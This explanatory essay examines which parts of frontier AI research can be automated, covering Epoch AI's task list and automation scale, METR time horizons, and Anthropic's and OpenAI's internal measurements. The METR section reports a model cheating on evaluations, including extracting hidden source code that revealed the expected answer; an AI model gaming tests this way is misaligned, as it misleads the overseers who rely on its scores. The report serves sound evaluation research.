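# Which parts of AI research can be automated, and which hold the rest back

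## What work goes into building a frontier model?

AI research automation is the use of AI systems to do work that improves AI systems. It ranges from help with a single step, such as finding a bug in a program, to whole projects done without people. It matters most at the few companies that build frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models among the most capable of their time. Much of the automation there uses agents, which are AI models that work toward a given goal in steps, using tools, for instance by running code and reading the results.

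The early computer scientist I. J. Good wrote in 1964 that an "intelligence explosion" would follow the first machine smarter than a human being. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) recounts this history and describes a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025. According to the report, frontier companies were already using their own best models to help build better ones. Participants with strong views on what comes next fell into two camps, one expecting fast progress to a high degree of automation and the other expecting slower progress that levels off early. Toner and colleagues add that new data may not settle the disagreement, because the camps start from different assumptions about how AI research works. They also found little research on what the work consists of.

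### From an idea to a released model

Suppose a researcher suspects that a model would fix bugs more reliably if its training rewarded it for first writing a test that reproduces the bug. This example is invented, but the steps that follow are typical.

The computing magazine ACM Queue describes a model as the file that remains after training on a body of data. The file holds a very large set of numbers, which training adjusts. Pre-training is the first large pass over text, and it gives the model its command of language and general knowledge. Post-training comes afterwards and shapes the model's skills and behaviour. The researcher proposes a new post-training recipe.

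A laboratory has more ideas than it has computing power ("compute") to test, so someone has to judge which ones deserve a trial before any results exist. People in the field call the ability to make these judgements well "research taste".

The next step is to write the code. The recipe relies on reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. The model attempts a task, and the training program computes a score for the attempt, called the reward, and strengthens whatever led to a high score. Someone has to rewrite that program to compute the new reward, then make it work with the laboratory's large existing codebase.

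The recipe also needs data, in this case thousands of broken programs, each with a reliable way to tell a real repair from a fake one. A task paired with its scoring rule is called a reinforcement learning environment. Someone has to collect or generate the environments, discard the defective ones, and check that none appear in the tests used later to evaluate the model. Language models already do some of this filtering. Toner and colleagues describe "LLM-as-a-judge", in which a large language model grades AI output that a person would once have graded, and report that it is used at massive scale to filter training data and grade solutions.

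The team can now run a small trial. It trains one small model with the old recipe and another with the new one, then compares them on an evaluation, which is a set of tasks with a method of scoring. A benchmark is an evaluation that many groups share. Sometimes no suitable evaluation exists and the team has to write one. If the new recipe does better, the team tries it on larger models, because the gain can vanish at larger scale.

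If the gain survives, the company uses the recipe in the large run, which trains the model it plans to release. This run uses a cluster of thousands of specialised chips and needs monitoring. *Infrastructure and platforms for training* describes how the team behind OPT-175B, a large language model from 2022, spent much of each day watching live charts. They paused the run when it became unstable, restarted it from a saved copy, reduced the size of the training steps when the error curve looked risky, and replaced failing machines.

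Then someone has to work out whether the model got better at repairs or learned to write tests that any repair would pass, and whether it got worse at something else. Developers also test the model for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems, and for behaviour they did not intend. Some of this work has to happen during the run. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an account of how the company uses agents in its own research, lists catching unsafe behaviour during training among the ordinary steps of development.

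The last step is deciding whether to release the model. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, classes this as a "go/no-go" decision, one whose effects would be severe or hard to reverse if it were wrong. Other examples are approving a costly pre-training run and weakening the oversight of agents. OpenAI says that people there still decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

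### Five kinds of work

Building a frontier model takes five kinds of work. The first, theory and ideas, involves forming hypotheses, planning experiments, interpreting the results and choosing what to try next. Coding means writing and fixing the programs for experiments and training runs. Systems engineering involves spreading a run over thousands of chips, keeping them busy, recovering from failures and, after release, keeping the model available to users. Data acquisition covers finding, generating and cleaning training data. Safety checks range from writing the tests to deciding what a worrying result means for the release.

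Toner and colleagues use a simpler, two-part division. They separate the tasks of research scientists, such as proposing hypotheses, designing evaluations and allocating compute, from those of research engineers, such as writing experiment code, fixing bugs and building datasets. They grant that the two roles overlap. This division is too coarse for the question of automation because it groups code, clusters and data together as engineering, and AI systems may not master the three at the same pace. Neither division includes the business work around the research, such as raising money, hiring, and buying or renting hardware, though no run would start without it.

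Tasks of the same kind also differ in how much they leave the worker to decide. *When AI builds itself*, by Claude's developer Anthropic, describes the difference through an employee's career. A newcomer gets a specific task, such as fixing a broken export button. A more experienced employee gets a goal without a method, such as finding out why a network slows down under heavy load. The most senior people decide which problems deserve work. The first two examples are both technical troubleshooting, but an AI system might manage one and fail at the other.

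### Epoch AI's list of tasks

Economists who study automation usually start from O*NET, the US government's catalogue of about 1,000 occupations and their tasks. The closest entry to a researcher at a frontier company is "Computer and Information Research Scientists", which lists 15 tasks. The first is to "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", which covers almost everything in the story above, from the reward code to the failing machines. The entry is so broad that it wouldn't change if an AI system took over half of the work.

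*Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), from the research institute Epoch AI, proposes a finer list, with more than sixty tasks drawn from the existing literature and from brainstorming. It sorts them into six phases. "Decide" covers what to work on, what to continue and where to put resources. "Design" covers research ideas and engineering plans, and "build" covers code and datasets. "Run" covers training and evaluation runs, the hardware, and serving the model to users. "Analyse" covers studying results, including other people's, and "communicate" covers sharing findings, feedback and decisions. The order resembles the loop of hypothesis, experiment and result that researchers described in Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (2024).

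Each phase has subcategories, which contain the tasks. The subcategories of "Run", for example, are monitoring runs, operating the hardware, and keeping the public service reliable. A task was split only if AI systems would plausibly take over its parts at very different times. Sorting by stage of training was also considered, but it was rejected because some tasks, such as writing experiment code, would appear in every stage and others would fit in none.

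The phases are divided by their order in a project and the five kinds of work by the skill involved, so one phase can include several kinds of work, and the same kind can appear in several phases. Here is roughly how they correspond for the software-repair recipe.

| Kind of work | Main phases | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Theory and ideas | Decide, design, analyse | Picking the recipe, planning the comparison, explaining an odd result |
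| Coding | Build, run | Writing the reward program, repairing it when a run crashes |
| Systems engineering | Design, build, run | Planning the use of the cluster, writing its software, replacing failed machines |
| Data acquisition | Design, build, analyse | Specifying the broken programs, producing them, checking whether bad ones distorted the result |
| Safety checks | Build, run, analyse, decide, communicate | Writing the tests, watching the run, reading the results, settling the release, reporting the risks |

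Safety checks affect the widest range of other work, as an episode at OpenAI illustrates. On August 7, 2026, the company had preliminary evidence from its analysis that its Astra model might have critical cyberattack abilities. It therefore decided to run Astra only in research environments with higher security, which changed what ran on the cluster. In the following week, the chips allotted to Astra-class models in the reinforcement learning work that OpenAI analysed fell by 59.2 percent, while the allotment to other models rose by 17.2 percent. A company that automated only the running of safety tests would have automated a small part of this process.

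### The scale from 0 to 5

Epoch rated every task by how far current AI systems automate it, on a scale from AL0 to AL5 (AL stands for "automation level"). The middle column of the table below condenses Epoch's definitions, and the right-hand column applies them to an invented example of a trial run that crashes overnight.

| Level | Meaning | The crashed run |
|---|---|---|
| 0, not used | AI adds nothing | An engineer reads the error logs and repairs the program alone |
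| 1, marginal | Occasional convenience; the work itself stays the same | The engineer asks a chatbot what an error message means |
| 2, assists | Meaningful speed-up of some parts; a person mostly drives and reviews everything | A model reads the logs and suggests causes; the engineer tests them and writes the repair |
| 3, collaborates | AI does large chunks under close direction | An agent writes the repair the engineer asked for; the engineer fits it into the program and restarts the run |
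| 4, leads | AI does most of the task from a high-level request; a person supervises and approves | The engineer says "get this run healthy again", corrects the agent once and approves the result |
| 5, autonomous | AI works from start to finish with little or no human involvement | An agent notices the crash, repairs the program and restarts the run while everyone sleeps |

The person's job changes most between levels 3 and 4, from coordinating the task to supervising the system. People use level 5 for tasks of very different sizes. Under Epoch's definition, a narrow task such as the crashed run could reach it. Anthropic applies the same scale to its own research, and Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, a newspaper report on those measurements, describes level 5 as a larger process in which the system would identify a problem, work out what to do about it, and develop, test and deploy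 a solution without human involvement.

*ZGCM-1* (2026) presents an open model for mathematics and search, and reports a similar rating by the development team of its own work. Nine of the team's core contributors each rated 11 categories of task on a five-level scale the team devised, and the team then agreed on a level for each category. Two categories, which together cover experimentation, monitoring and deployment engineering, were rated highest, at level 4, where AI works independently towards objectives that people set. Designing model architectures and designing learning algorithms were rated lowest, at level 2, where AI carries out procedures that people have specified, and no contributor rated either above 3. The other seven categories were rated at level 3. Nine people judging their own project is weak evidence, and theirs was not a frontier model, so the levels may not apply at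 the largest companies. The ordering, with operations above design, is more useful than the levels themselves.

Epoch AI published its proposal in a newsletter whose posts give their writers' views, not necessarily the institute's. The proposal calls its own ratings "quite subjective" and suggests that tests inside the companies could replace them. It also says that the list probably misses tasks or describes some wrongly, and it asks readers for corrections. Pistillo and colleagues point out that the list includes research decisions, such as which experiment to run next or whether to commit a large amount of compute, but leaves out safety-critical ones, such as whether to relax the monitoring of agents.

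More fundamentally, the authors concede that a list of human tasks could miss what matters, because future AI systems may make progress in ways that do not resemble human research. For example, human researchers write memos to tell each other what they found, but AI systems may have other ways to share findings. Memos could then drop out of the process without any AI system having learned to write a good one.

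A headline figure such as "the share of tasks automated", which the authors would like to track one day, also depends on how finely the tasks are divided. Because people disagree about tasks that call for taste, the authors deliberately divided those more finely than others. If those tasks are also the last to be automated, the finer division adds unautomated entries to the list and lowers the share, even though nothing in the laboratories has changed. The list is therefore better for showing where AI helps than for measuring how much it helps.

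### The jagged frontier and the bottleneck

The kind of unevenness the ZGCM-1 team found is called the jagged frontier, a term from a 2023 study by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, Ethan Mollick and co-authors. It means that the line between what AI does well and what it does badly doesn't match what people find easy or hard. In *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, Toner illustrates this with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and other models of its generation, which correctly answered about half of a set of doctoral-level science questions but struggled to tell whether two lines in a picture crossed once or twice. Those models are long out of date, and the particular failures change with each generation. In a National Bureau of Economic Research paper, McHale, Oettl and a co-author (2026) find the same unevenness across the stages of scientific work, with strong AI tools for design and subtler ones for coming up with questions.

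A bottleneck is a step that limits the speed of the whole process, however fast the other steps become. Say the software-repair recipe takes ten weeks, six for code and data and four for training runs and human decisions. If agents cut the six weeks to three days, the project still takes more than four weeks, so it is only a little more than twice as fast. Training runs and human decisions now take up nearly all of that time. OpenAI expects the same shift in its own research, with the tasks that are hardest to automate taking up a growing share of researchers' effort. Besides human tasks, OpenAI counts compute as a limit on progress, one that may matter more as other limits ease.

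## What makes one research task easier to automate than another?

The tasks that AI systems learn last will slow down the rest of AI research. Six properties help predict how easily a task can be automated: whether a verifier exists (an automatic test or measurement of whether the work succeeded), how fast and cheap the feedback is, how clear the goal is, how long the task runs, how much unwritten context it needs, and whether it depends on other people or outside parties. How hard people find a task is a poor guide to how easily it can be automated.

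### Verifiers and fast feedback

Verifiers matter because developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, which needs a score for every attempt. When a program can compute that score, the model can make an enormous number of practice attempts without anyone reading them. Mathematics problems with known answers and code that comes with tests both suit this well. Toner attributes the rapid progress in mathematics and coding to this.

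A model can't practise strategic decisions in this way. In *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) points out that their consequences can take a long time to appear and are hard to trace back to the decision. A developer could pay experts to grade the model's decisions instead, but experts are slow and expensive, and they disagree.

This is the main explanation for the jagged frontier. Two tasks can look equally hard to a person although the model has had vast practice at one and almost none at the other. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, suggest that reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards may make models more uneven, but they do not test the idea. They do propose a way to measure unevenness. For each task *i*, take the model's score *x*, subtract the human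 average μ and divide by the human standard deviation σ:

z_i = (x_i − μ_i) / σ_i

A model's z-value on a task is the number of standard deviations it scores above or below people, with extreme values capped at a limit such as 3. The "jaggedness index" is the standard deviation of these z-values across all the tasks, so a model that is equally far above people at everything gets 0. In the worked example, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro is 1.99 standard deviations above people on a mathematics contest and 1.02 below them on visual puzzles, which gives an index of 1.50. The later Gemini 3 Pro gets 0.91, but two benchmarks are too few to show that models are becoming more even in general. Both benchmarks are also scored automatically, so the example doesn't compare tasks that have a verifier with tasks that don't.

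Speed and cost determine how much practice a verifier can provide. A test that takes one minute allows 1,440 attempts a day on one machine, while a training run that takes three weeks allows about 17 a year. *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* (2025) makes this point about research ideas, since evidence on whether an idea was good is sparse and arrives long afterwards. The essay also lists parts of research for which a laboratory could produce plenty of scored examples, including turning instructions into code, finding bugs, spotting anomalies in data and monitoring experiments.

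### Goals, context and other people

An agent with a clear goal can tell when it has finished. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus describes a test task from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, in which the agent has to write payment-processing software. The 3,000-word specification sets out rules for matching payments across time zones and currencies. Human experts needed almost 24 hours on average, but they did not have to work out what the customer wanted. A researcher investigating why a model got worse at reading long documents starts with much less guidance and has to decide what would count as an answer. People may also disagree afterwards about whether the researcher did the work well, as Lee (2026) notes of workplace tasks in general in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*.

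Context is easy to supply to a model when it already exists as text. For example, a user can paste a codebase into the model's context window, which holds the text the model can take in at once. Toner contrasts this with the work of a colleague who manages research finances at Georgetown University. The colleague has to use several awkward web portals, deal with some out-of-date guidance, and know whom to ask for an exception. Laboratories also have unwritten knowledge, such as an engineer's memory of why a similar run failed last spring.

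Toner's colleague also needs people to answer her emails. A data supplier wants to negotiate, an outside tester has other clients, and a chip delivery arrives late. A more capable agent might write better emails, but it would still have to wait for the replies.

### How errors compound

Long tasks are harder partly because they offer more chances to go wrong. If a task has *n* steps, each step succeeds with probability *p*, and one failure ruins the whole task, the chance of success is *pⁿ*. A 20-step task succeeds only 36% of the time if each step is 95% reliable, and 82% of the time if each is 99% reliable. The chance of success drops below one half at the 14th step with 95% reliability and at the 69th with 99%, so this modest gain in reliability lets an agent handle a task about five times as long.

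The formula assumes that nobody fixes mistakes. Suppose an agent makes an error in 5% of its steps but notices and fixes four out of five of them. Then only 1% of steps leave an error behind, and the chance of finishing twenty steps rises from 36% to 82%. A test at the end of the task also helps. If an agent succeeds 36% of the time, it has an 89% chance of at least one success in five independent attempts, but without a test it can't tell which result to keep. A verifier is therefore useful both in training and while the agent works.

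Self-correction helps much less when errors share a cause. If the agent misunderstands the goal at the start, every later step and every new attempt can fail for the same reason. AISI reports that AI systems are often confidently wrong, which makes them poor judges of when to go back. *Revisiting bottlenecks in automated AI research*, a short blog post, describes a task its writer regularly gives models, which is to re-implement a paper of his that evolves three-dimensional shapes to resemble a word such as "elephant". The original program has only about 500 lines. Models could run and debug their code in the background, but they followed false leads or made wrong assumptions to get around a failure, and they were bad at judging by eye whether the shapes looked right. He expected later models to overcome all of these problems within a year.

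### METR's time horizon

The best-known measure of task length is METR's time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time the task takes a skilled human. METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's o3 model at about 110 minutes and found that the horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

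METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures an agent's time horizon. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. For the rest, it uses estimates or times from quality checks. It then runs an agent six times on each task and fits an S-shaped curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The 50% horizon is the human time at which the predicted chance is 50%. It measures how hard a task the agent can do, not how long the agent can keep running. Agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they can complete.

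The estimates have become less certain as models have improved. Lee gives about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The estimate for Claude Mythos Preview is 16 hours or more, but METR considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable on that set of tasks. According to The Decoder, only five of the 228 tasks are that long. The human times for long tasks are also uncertain, because METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of the suite's 31 tasks of eight hours or more when it released the current version in January.

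In November 2026, METR published results from a larger set of tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites The Information for the main result, that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week and that the horizon now doubles every 3.6 months. These figures are second-hand, so their exact values deserve some caution.

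At its 50% horizon, an agent fails half the time. METR also reports an 80% horizon, which Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts at about 4 hours for Mythos Preview, at most a quarter of its 50% horizon. If errors occurred at a constant rate, the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon. The gap is wider because tasks of the same length vary in difficulty. GPT-5, for example, had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

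Cheating can distort the figure even more. METR counts a run as cheating when the model raises its score by exploiting a bug in the test or using a forbidden method. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The estimate depends almost entirely on how METR treats these runs.

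| Treatment of the cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the suite's reliable range |

METR does not consider any of the three a robust measurement. The episode also shows a general problem with verifiers, which reward the wrong behaviour when a model can fool them. If a training environment has the same flaw, reinforcement learning will strengthen the cheating along with the skill.

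### Clean tasks and messy research

Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of how its tasks differ from ordinary work. A program scores every task, no task involves other agents, and few require careful use of a scarce resource or penalise mistakes. The tasks are also self-contained, with clear instructions. METR therefore varies the length of its tasks while keeping most of their other properties close to the values most favourable to automation. Its time horizon is a reasonable guide to research tasks that share those values, but it is probably too optimistic for the rest. METR's follow-up work also suggests this, since success drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of relying on the automatic score.

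Using internal company records, Naam estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on real tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, though the comparison is rough. He adjusted the OpenAI figure upward to account for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. He concludes that charts like METR's are badly misleading about real work.

Part of the gap between METR's time horizons and the one at OpenAI comes from whom METR times. METR measures how long tasks take people who are new to a project, and Naam grants that an insider might be up to ten times faster. A task that takes a newcomer four hours could then take an insider as little as 24 minutes, which is not far from the 16-minute horizon at OpenAI. But the four-hour figure is for a model from early 2026. For newer models, Naam extrapolates from a general capability index and gets an 80% horizon 33 times as long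 as the one at OpenAI, which is more than familiarity alone would explain. The extrapolation is uncertain, so the safest conclusion is that clean tasks overstate what agents can do in a laboratory, by an amount nobody has measured well.

### Two tasks compared

Two tasks come up in any large training project. An engineer makes a piece of training code run faster, and a research lead decides whether a new training recipe that did well in small trials should go into a much larger run. The ratings below are judgements about typical cases.

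| Property | Making training code faster | Deciding whether to scale up a recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier | Favourable: a clock measures the speed, and a comparison with the old program's results catches most errors | Unfavourable: small trials give hints, and nobody learns how the rejected option would have done |
| Feedback | Favourable: minutes, often on a few chips | Unfavourable: weeks or months, on much of the cluster |
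| Goal | Favourable: less time, same results | Unfavourable: skill, cost, safety and the release date compete |
| Length | Mixed: from hours to days | Mixed: the decision may take an afternoon, the evidence for it weeks |
| Unwritten context | Mostly favourable: the code is text, though some quirks of the hardware may not be | Unfavourable: earlier failures, private doubts about a benchmark |
| Other people | Mostly favourable: usually one reviewer | Unfavourable: several teams want the same chips |

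The two tasks are similar only in length, and length alone doesn't determine whether a task can be automated. If it did, an agent that could handle a week of engineering should also be able to handle a decision that takes an afternoon, but OpenAI still leaves that decision to people.

Smaller pieces of the second task are much more like the first. An agent can collect the results of the small trials, check them for bugs and plot how the gain changes with model size. Each of these steps has a fairly clear goal and gives quick feedback. People then have less to do, but their remaining work has no verifier.

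### Is it only length, or only effort?

Some forecasts are based almost entirely on task length. They extend the trend in time horizons and predict that AI systems will take over a research project once their time horizon exceeds the project's length. Using the older seven-month doubling time, AISI projected that AI systems would be able to do month-long software tasks by 2030. Newer estimates of the doubling time would bring that date forward.

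OpenAI's records from October 2026 only partly support this view. Agents succeeded at an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and at 35% of those that would take four to eight. This drop is mild compared with what a constant error rate would produce, since doubling the length would then square the chance of success and reduce 46% to 21%. The kind of work made a bigger difference. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

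These figures do not come from a controlled experiment. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over. They may give agents only the more routine long tasks, which would make length look less important than it is. The kinds of work may also differ in typical task length.

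Verifiers help a great deal, but the records also show that they don't fully explain which tasks agents can do. Agents have one of their lowest success rates on code that serves models, even though that code has tests and its speed can be measured. This may be because writing such code is a broader task than speeding up one piece of it, since the code has to fit into a large system. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives success rates of 69% for communication and 43% for building research infrastructure, although no automatic test can determine whether a summary is helpful. Summaries may be easier because they are short and the agent already has all the information it needs.

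The other rival explanation is effort. *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* argues that coding agents pulled ahead because the AI industry is small, can pursue only a few priorities, and chose to automate its own engineering first. This plausibly explains why programming is so far ahead of, say, event planning. Companies can also record what their own researchers type and train models to imitate it, an advantage they lack in most other professions.

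Effort explains less about the differences within AI research. The companies badly want help with choosing and designing research, and OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. Yet on METR's new tasks, the models still did worse where the work required judgement. For instance, METR asked them to design evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Lack of effort may still be the explanation if developers have only recently turned to such work, but the same essay gives a reason why effort produces results slowly there, which is that good evidence about an idea comes rarely and late.

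Effort is also hard to separate from the six properties, because developers work first on tasks they can score. They can change the properties too. A company that writes down why past runs failed turns unwritten context into text, and one that records every small trial and the large run that followed has started to build a verifier for the scaling decision. But it would still collect new examples only as fast as it could afford large runs.

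## How much of each part do AI systems do today?

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each published measurements of AI's part in their whole research process, from choosing projects to reporting results. Anthropic rated how much of each kind of task its model Claude does, but published one set of figures for all its research together. OpenAI sorted its agents' output by kind of work, but did not sort the work of its people. Neither company therefore gives a complete answer for each part.

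### Anthropic's automation index

Anthropic introduced its "R&D Automation Index" on 17 September in a post by Marina Favaro and Phillie Wright. According to Globaia, which redrew the results as charts, Anthropic divided the work of making its models into 378 kinds of task, such as designing an experiment or fixing a broken training run. Claude then rated each kind of task for each month on Epoch AI's scale from 0 to 5. The evidence came from internal work records, which Mint says included Slack messages.

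In August 2025, most of the work was at level 2, where AI assists. The share at level 4, where Claude leads and a person supervises, was still under 1% in February 2026 but then grew quickly.

| Month in 2026 | Share of work that Claude led |
|---|---|
| February | Under 1% |
| March | 1% |
| April | 3% |
| May | 12% |
| June | 14% |
| July | 22% |
| August | 26% |

By August, more than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5. Ghaffary wrote in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Claude collaborates with staff on about 90% of their work, but that figure includes the 26% that Claude leads. Roughly two thirds of the work was therefore at level 3, where Claude works under close direction, although the headlines were about the 26%.

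The growth may look more abrupt than it was, because the scale has steps. If Claude gets slightly better at a task every month, the rating stays at 3 while the task needs close direction, then moves to 4. If many tasks reach that point at about the same time, the share jumps. The rise from 3% to 12% between April and May therefore doesn't necessarily mean that Claude became four times as useful.

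### Claude as the judge of Claude

Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work and the lack of standard methods, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. Anthropic tested Claude's ratings by comparing them with staff ratings. Globaia reports that Claude and staff chose the same level 59% of the time and were within one level of each other 97% of the time. Two staff members rating the same task chose the same level only 35% of the time.

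This does not show that Claude is a better judge than the staff, because a rater can agree with people more often than they agree with each other just by picking the most common answer. Suppose half the staff would rate a task 3, 30% would rate it 4 and 20% would rate it 2. Two of them chosen at random would agree 38% of the time, while a rater who always answers 3 would agree with 50% of them. The comparison does suggest that Claude's ratings are not wildly different from a typical employee's, and that the levels are hard for anyone to tell apart.

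The headline figure depends on the line between levels 3 and 4, so an error of one level matters a great deal. Random errors don't cancel out, because far more work is at level 3 than at level 4. If 20% of the work were truly at level 4 and 72% at level 3, and one task in ten at each level were misclassified as the other, the index would show about 25% at level 4. The index's early results limit how large this effect could have been. If half the work was already at level 3 in March, errors at that rate would have produced a level-4 share of at least 5%, but the index showed 1%. More tasks may be close to the line now, so the exact figure of 26% is doubtful, but the rise since the spring is too large to come mostly from such errors.

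A bias that Claude and the staff share would be harder to detect. Slack messages may record that an agent fixed a run but omit the hour an engineer spent steering it, and the engineer may forget that hour too. Anthropic had used an earlier staff survey to argue that the risk from automated research was low. METR (2026) had already judged that survey to be little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and because earlier research had shown that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get.

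METR's later work at Anthropic is another reason to be cautious about staff impressions. The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive on average, while METR found that the company's benchmark scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025. Both could be true if other steps hold the research back, but the gap is wide enough that staff opinion shouldn't be the only test of the index.

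No outside group appears to have checked the ratings. METR had access to Anthropic's internal data from mid-August to late October, but NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* describes METR's main questions as whether progress had sped up and how much of that was due to AI. Even if a company is right about its speed, it can be wrong about how its work is divided between people and agents.

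Anthropic plans to publish the index regularly, but in November the latest month on Globaia's charts was still August. On 5 November, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish promised a report "in the coming weeks" on the speed of progress inside the company, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

### Which tasks does AI lead?

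The monthly figures don't show which of the 378 kinds of task Claude leads. The best available substitute is Epoch AI's June 2026 ratings of the tasks on its own list, which describe how researchers and engineers at frontier companies typically work. Globaia's chart of these ratings has no task at level 5. Writing code, reviewing code, generating training data and launching runs are at level 4. Choosing what to work on, allocating compute and deciding what to release are at level 1, where AI helps people think but has little effect on how they work.

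The ratings describe usual practice, not the most that AI could do. A low rating may mean that AI does the task badly, or that a company doesn't want to hand it over. For example, a company would probably want a person to be responsible for deciding what to release, even if a model could make that decision well.

The ratings mostly fit the previous section's pattern, with high levels where tests exist and feedback is quick. Generating training data is a partial exception. An agent can produce a million practice problems in a day, but their value becomes clear only after a model has trained on them, so a level 4 for producing data doesn't mean AI leads the whole job of supplying good data.

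If one agent writes code and another reviews it, the person in charge may approve it based mostly on the second agent's report. So two companies could both rate their coding at level 4 while their engineers read very different amounts of code.

### What OpenAI's agents produce

OpenAI took the output of the coding agents that its research organisation used between January and August 2026 and sorted it into Epoch's six phases and their categories. It measured the output in tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes.

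In January, code for research and infrastructure was the largest category of output. By August, output had grown in every category, especially in technical help and monitoring runs. High-level planning remained a very small share of the total.

Each category's share of tokens doesn't show how much of that kind of work AI does. Suppose an agent recommends in 300 words that a team drop one project and start another, then writes 30,000 words of code and logs for the new one. Planning makes up only about 1% of its output, although the recommendation determined everything else. Planning would be a small share of the text even if agents did all of it. OpenAI's direct statement that its staff set priorities and judge which ideas to pursue is better evidence that people still choose the direction there.

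Volume can also make agents look more useful than they are. An agent that checks a training run every few minutes writes a report each time, even on nights when nothing goes wrong. If OpenAI had its agents check twice as often, the category would grow, but the agents wouldn't be any more useful.

Token counts can't show whether researchers need less of each other's time for technical help, but OpenAI has some indirect evidence that they do. Several teams used to hold office hours where researchers could get help with experiments that didn't work. Attendance declined in 2026, and one team stopped holding the sessions to spend the time on other improvements. Posts also fell in one of the main internal channels for technical questions, and as far as OpenAI knows, the questions didn't move to another channel staffed by people. The company calls part of this evidence anecdotal.

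### Agents' hours and people's hours

By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, agents had run for less time in total than people had worked. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, so four agents that each run for six hours count as three agent-workdays. The count is the same whether all four succeed or three pursue the same dead end.

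Jungco (2026) points out in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* that the number can sound like three additional researchers for each human one. The true equivalent could be lower, because some of the agents' hours are wasted and many are spent on work that no one would have paid a person to do, such as watching a stable run all night. It could also be higher, because agents usually work faster than people, so a productive agent-hour can be worth more than a human hour.

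Use also varied widely around the average. The median researcher used more than $600 of agent work a day, at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers. The heaviest tenth used more than $7,000 a day. OpenAI counts everyone in the research organisation as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure, so the figures don't describe any particular job.

Its success figures are better evidence of what the agents achieve. An AI classifier estimated how long each task researchers gave to agents would have taken a person, and judged whether the agent had succeeded. Over the latest six months, more than half of the successful tasks estimated at four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. In the same report, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including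 some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The intervention rate shows that agents often needed that direction even on tasks of four to eight hours. But the rate counts a one-line correction the same as an afternoon of help, so the amount of human work behind each success is unknown.

The classifier also left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. This is sensible for measuring success, but it probably removes many of the tasks described in the previous section as hardest to automate. For example, researchers can check whether an agent's bug fix works, but they may never find out whether its advice on which experiment to run was good. The success rates therefore probably overstate how well AI systems do at research in general.

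OpenAI reports that success rates generally rose between January and July for tasks of several lengths. Naam read the company's success data in September as essentially flat. Even if they agreed on the trend, it would be hard to interpret, because researchers may change which tasks they give agents. If they give better agents harder tasks of the same length, the success rate can stay the same. Giving every new model the same tasks, as METR does, would avoid this problem.

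OpenAI's October success rates, which are broken down by kind of task, are the closest either company has come to reporting how well agents do each part of AI research. They cover only the tasks researchers chose to delegate, so a high success rate doesn't show how much of that kind of work people did themselves.

### Why the two companies' figures can't be compared

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
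| What it measured | How far AI does each kind of task | How much agents write, how long they run and how often they succeed |
| Who judged the work | Claude, from work records | An AI classifier, from tasks given to agents |
| Work that people do without agents | Included | Counted only as total working time |
| Main result | 26% at level 4 and over 90% at level 3 or above | 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday; interventions in over half of successful 4 to 8 hour tasks |
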